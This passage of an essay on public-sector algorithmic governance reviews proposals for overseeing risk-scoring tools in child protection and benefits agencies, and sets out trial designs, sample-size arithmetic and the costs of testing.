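*Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2025) proposes giving the main role in oversight to agencies that already know the field. A child-protection agency, for example, would judge a risk score by the standards of child protection, whereas a new AI regulator might concentrate on the model. Mulligan and Bamberger also want government to hire more technical experts and involve affected people throughout a system's life. Their examples come from the Biden administration, in which Mulligan was a senior technology official, so she is partly assessing a programme she worked on.

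An agency's knowledge of its field is a good safeguard against a vendor's narrow idea of success. But if most child-protection agencies had used scores for ten years, the scores might have influenced the profession's standards. Someone would still need to compare those standards with the law and with decisions made without scores.

In *The Automated State*, Engstrom (2024) doubts that legislatures will pass demanding new rules, because for every scandal there is a case in which automation made government fairer or more efficient. He also worries that extra scrutiny will make cautious agencies more cautious. If that scrutiny applies only to automated systems, agencies may leave good tools unused and keep using worse methods that nobody examines.

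He would mostly adapt existing administrative law. One option is to require notice and comment when staff must follow a system's output, but not when the output is only a recommendation. Courts could apply that distinction without new legislation. But Kentucky's judges changed their decisions after receiving recommendations, even when the score gave them no new information. An agency could also avoid review by calling its system advisory, much as Austria's employment service did when critics raised concerns.

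Engstrom also criticises checks that examine a system only once, before launch or after it has done harm, because designers make many important choices in between. Approval before use has this weakness unless later monitoring can lead to changes.

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) gives more practical advice to American benefits agencies. It recommends giving recipients formal oversight powers, including at least a right to obtain information from the agency and its contractors. Recipients would be paid for this work without losing benefits. The agency would publish regular reports and use them to reconsider whether the system is still justified.

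Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also want managers to investigate when staff suddenly override the system less often. If a system regularly gives people with cerebral palsy too few hours of home care, senior staff should correct the system instead of leaving caseworkers to fix each case. They acknowledge that research doesn't yet show which forms of human oversight work best in benefits offices.

### Measures for particular changes

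These proposals say little about how to measure a tool's effect on its users. An agency could use six measures, each suited to a particular kind of change:

| Measure | Change it addresses | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Test decisions as well as predictions before adoption | Decision weight | Green and Chen found signs of a change among members of the public |
| Make accepting and rejecting equally costly | Conduct | In an online experiment, people accepted more errors when they had to correct the ones they marked |
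| Record an initial judgement before showing advice | Belief | Helped in some experiments, but Colorado's results point the other way |
| Keep an unaided baseline | Conduct and skill | Trials found little average effect on a Wisconsin judge's decisions, but fewer injuries among children in Colorado |
| Use reviewers who don't work with the tool | Attention | Allegheny County does this for home visits, and an Australian tribunal overturned Robodebt debts |
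| Record developers' value choices and reopen them on a date | Developers' decision weights | Amsterdam chose its fairness measure before the pilot and cancelled when the model failed |

To test how the score affects decisions, an agency could adapt Green and Chen's experiment for its own officials. All the officials would decide the same invented files, but only a random half of the officials would see the score. They would estimate the risk in each file only after making all their decisions. Using invented files would remove most of the officials' fear of being blamed for what they decide.

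Requiring equal effort to accept or reject a recommendation need not add much paperwork. In the earlier example of a caseworker with 100 recommendations, requiring a six-minute explanation for every rejection reduced rejections from 30 to 18 and took 108 minutes. The agency could instead require explanations for 20 decisions chosen at random, whether acceptances or rejections. This would take 120 minutes and remove the incentive to accept. Developers would read only about six explanations of rejections instead of 18, but they could still see which 30 recommendations the caseworker had rejected.

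Asking officials for a judgement before they see the tool's advice shows how far the advice moves them. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite research in which wrong advice had less influence on people who had already made their own judgement. But officials who have committed to a judgement may also dismiss good advice. That may be why the score seemed to matter less to Douglas County's teams, who saw it last, than to those in the large Colorado county.

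The initial judgements would also be useful as a long-term record. If officials' first estimates on a fixed set of test files moved towards the tool's typical answers over several years, the officials would have learned something from the tool and be applying it unaided. This test works only if officials make a serious estimate each time, but a busy official could type 50 per cent in every box to reach the next screen.

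Engstrom describes how Allegheny County shows risk scores to call workers but withholds them from the caseworkers who visit homes and make removal decisions. If caseworkers saw the scores, a high score could help bring about the removal it predicted. Withholding the scores doesn't completely separate caseworkers from the tool, because they still know that somebody thought the family worth visiting.

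For developers, the record should state which outcome the team chose to predict, which errors it considered worse, and where it set the cut-off and why. *Procurement as Policy*, an earlier article by Mulligan and Bamberger, proposes "contestable design", which exposes such choices so that people can keep revising them. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, would require a file on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An update that in effect changed the rule the model applies would need a new public process. A fixed review date would also catch cases where the people using the software have changed but the software has not.

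### Designing an unaided baseline

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose "prospective benchmarking". An agency that adopts a tool would randomly choose some cases for staff to handle without it, then compare the results. For example, the US Social Security Administration could switch off Insight, software that flags possible errors in disability decisions, for a random set of cases.

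Choosing offices at random matters because those that volunteer for a new method may differ from the rest. The Social Security Administration compared branches that chose to group similar cases with branches that refused. Engstrom and Ho point out that the volunteers' managers may have been more committed to improvement.

Suppose a benefits agency refuses 30 per cent of claims and wants to know whether a new tool has raised that to 34 per cent. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates, the number of cases it needs in each group is

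*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the agency an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of this size. The agency therefore needs about 2,130 cases with the tool and 2,130 without it. Detecting a rise of 2 points would take nearly four times as many.

This calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that officials handle the unaided ones as they did before the tool arrived. The second assumption fails if the same officials handle both groups and carry habits from one to the other. Suppose they refuse 34 per cent of claims with the tool and 32 per cent without it, up from 30 per cent before it arrived. The tool has caused a 4-point rise, but the two groups differ by only 2 points. With 2,130 cases in each group, the agency would have only about a 28 per cent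 chance of detecting a difference. If the habit carried over completely, both groups would have the same refusal rate.

Engstrom and Ho recognise this problem and suggest including reviewers who had long experience before the tool was introduced. That could help for a few years, until those reviewers leave, but they may also pick up new habits if they work with the tool.

It is safer to randomise officials, so that some use the tool for every case and others never use it. Officials may still learn from colleagues, so randomising whole offices gives better protection. Both designs need more cases because one strict official can make 100 similar decisions, which tell the agency less than 100 decisions by different people. The number of cases has to be multiplied by

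1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of cases per official or office, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between them. These are examples with invented values of *ρ*:

| What the agency randomises | Cases each | *ρ* | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | – | – | 2,130 cases |
| Officials | 100 | 0.02 | 64 officials, 6,400 cases |
| Offices | 1,000 | 0.01 | 24 offices, 24,000 cases |

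A small agency may not have enough staff for this trial. With 20 officials in each group and the same *ρ*, no number of cases would give it an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 4-point rise, because one group might have been stricter from the start. With 100 cases per official, it could reliably detect only a rise of about 7 points or more. Comparing each official with their own earlier decisions would help, and so would running the trial jointly with similar agencies.

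A baseline can also harm claimants. If the tool reduces wrong decisions from 20 to 15 per cent, withholding it from 6,400 claims causes 320 more of them, but if the tool increases wrong decisions by the same amount, withholding it prevents 320. The agency runs the trial because it doesn't know which is true. The trial also keeps some officials in practice at deciding cases themselves, which Engstrom and Ho count as a separate benefit.

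Staff may try to influence the result. Officials who fear for their jobs could work unusually hard on the cases they decide without the tool, while those who like the tool could handle those cases badly. Engstrom and Ho suggest having teams review these cases, because it would be harder for one person on a team to do poor work unnoticed.

### Officials without the tool are biased too

An unaided baseline shows how officials decided before they had the tool, and those decisions may have been unfair, as they were in Amsterdam. An agency that treats its old practice as the correct standard would count every change as damage, including a fall in discrimination.

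The agency should therefore ask how the tool changes officials' decisions and how officials change the tool's, then judge all the results by the same measures. If it rejects a tool for wrongly flagging 12 per cent of applicants, it should also publish the percentage its caseworkers wrongly flag. If that is 15 per cent, the agency still needs to reduce its errors after rejecting the tool. Green notes that an agency can reject an algorithm and also change its existing practice.

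The tool may deserve a stricter standard than caseworkers, because a hundred caseworkers have different prejudices, some of which cancel out, while a single model applies the same bias to everyone. But an agency can correct one model faster than it can retrain a hundred people, and people in the same office often share a prejudice. Whichever standard it chooses, the agency needs to measure bias in both the tool and the caseworkers.

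Mistakes can be hard to measure because some decisions prevent anyone from learning whether they were right. When a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court. A judge who detains every doubtful defendant will seem to make few mistakes among those released. The Colorado trial avoided this problem by counting hospital visits for every child in each group, whether or not anyone had investigated the family. Bail researchers could also compare all the defendants in each group, but they would have to count the days people spent in jail as well, or the strictest judges would always look best.

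### Who decides whether a change is an improvement?

Suppose officials used to treat a wrongful refusal of benefits as twice as bad as a wrongful payment, and after a year with a tool they treat it as three times as bad. Using the tool may have led them to take hardship seriously or made them careless with public money. Measuring this shift can't show which ratio is right. The officials shouldn't decide that alone, because the tool may have changed the standard they would use.

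An elected council could set the standard before the agency adopts the tool. Few councillors would want to announce how many wrongful payments are as bad as one wrongful refusal, but they could decide 30 invented claims, each with a stated chance of being invalid. If they pay claims with up to a 67 per cent chance of being invalid and refuse the rest, they are treating a wrongful refusal as twice as bad as a wrongful payment. If officials later pay claims with up to a 75 per cent chance, they are treating it as three times as bad. The council can then accept the change or object to it in public.

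Councils can be wrong too. Dutch politicians were demanding tougher action on fraud when the tax authority introduced its childcare benefits model. Mulligan and Bamberger want governance to prioritize human and public rights, and a council's choice would have to respect those rights. Recipients also need a say because the surveys in the United States and Britain found that other people misjudge what recipients want.

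People who take part in reviewing a tool can end up supporting it. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found that most participants in one exercise supported a tool for improving response operations in their area after weighing its benefits and risks. Public approval may therefore be easier to get than agencies fear, though people asked about a benefit-fraud score might answer differently.

### Overseers and their own measures

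Overseers also work with numbers, which may change how they see the system. Suppose an inspectorate decides that a healthy override rate is between 5 and 15 per cent. An agency with a rate of 3 per cent tells its staff to override more often, and they reverse some trivial recommendations. The rate rises to 8 per cent and the inspectorate is satisfied, although the serious mistakes remain. After a few years, new inspectors may come to equate a rate of 8 per cent with good oversight.

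Mulligan and Bamberger cite other scholars' warning that regulators who focus on reducing risk can come to rely on a narrow set of management techniques and care mainly about efficiency and process. Engstrom cites research showing that oversight can become a checklist that an organisation completes without changing what it does. The monitoring in the example could fail in the same way. An agency that watches refusal rates may overlook claimants who give up because the application takes four months.

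Every overseer is subject to such influences, but they don't all need to share the same ones. Suppose two bodies each miss 30 per cent of a system's serious faults. If each body's misses are independent of the other's, only 9 per cent of the faults will get past both. If they rely on the same dashboard and miss the same faults, the full 30 per cent will get past both.

Overseers should use different kinds of evidence. One body could analyse the agency's statistics while another reads a random set of complete files before seeing any statistics. Recipients could also choose some cases for review. During Robodebt, the department's statistics made the scheme look successful, but tribunal members saw the flaw in individual cases. The department didn't apply their rulings to other people's debts, so the body that reads the files needs the power to make an agency respond.

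### Cost and delay

Public review can be slow. Caputo reports that changing one number in an American air-quality standard took three years and required the government to process 700,000 comments. He also reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Testing each of those 445 in a separate trial with 128 officials would involve nearly 57,000 officials. Many of the uses probably don't involve decisions about individuals, and some could share a trial, but agencies would still have to choose which to test first.

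Suppose testing delays a tool by a year, and the tool would prevent ten wrongful refusals a month if it worked but cause ten a month if it didn't. If the tool is good, the delay results in 120 wrongful refusals. If it is bad and would otherwise have run for four years, roughly as long as Robodebt, testing prevents 480. Assuming the tests would detect a bad tool, testing is worthwhile if the chance that the tool is bad is above 20 per cent. If the agency would have noticed and stopped a bad tool after one year anyway, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

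Oversight also takes staff and money. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say that agencies should count these costs when they decide whether to adopt a system, because the costs will probably offset some of the expected savings. If oversight would use up all the savings, saving money is not a good reason to adopt the system.

An agency could shorten the delay by testing the tool briefly with its own staff, then asking for approval to use it in a random half of its offices for a year. Half the public would get any benefit immediately, and the other offices would provide the baseline. But by the end of the year the agency may have signed contracts, moved staff and promised savings, which would make stopping harder. It would need to commit beforehand to which results would end the trial, as Amsterdam did, and leave the final decision to someone whose budget doesn't depend on the tool.
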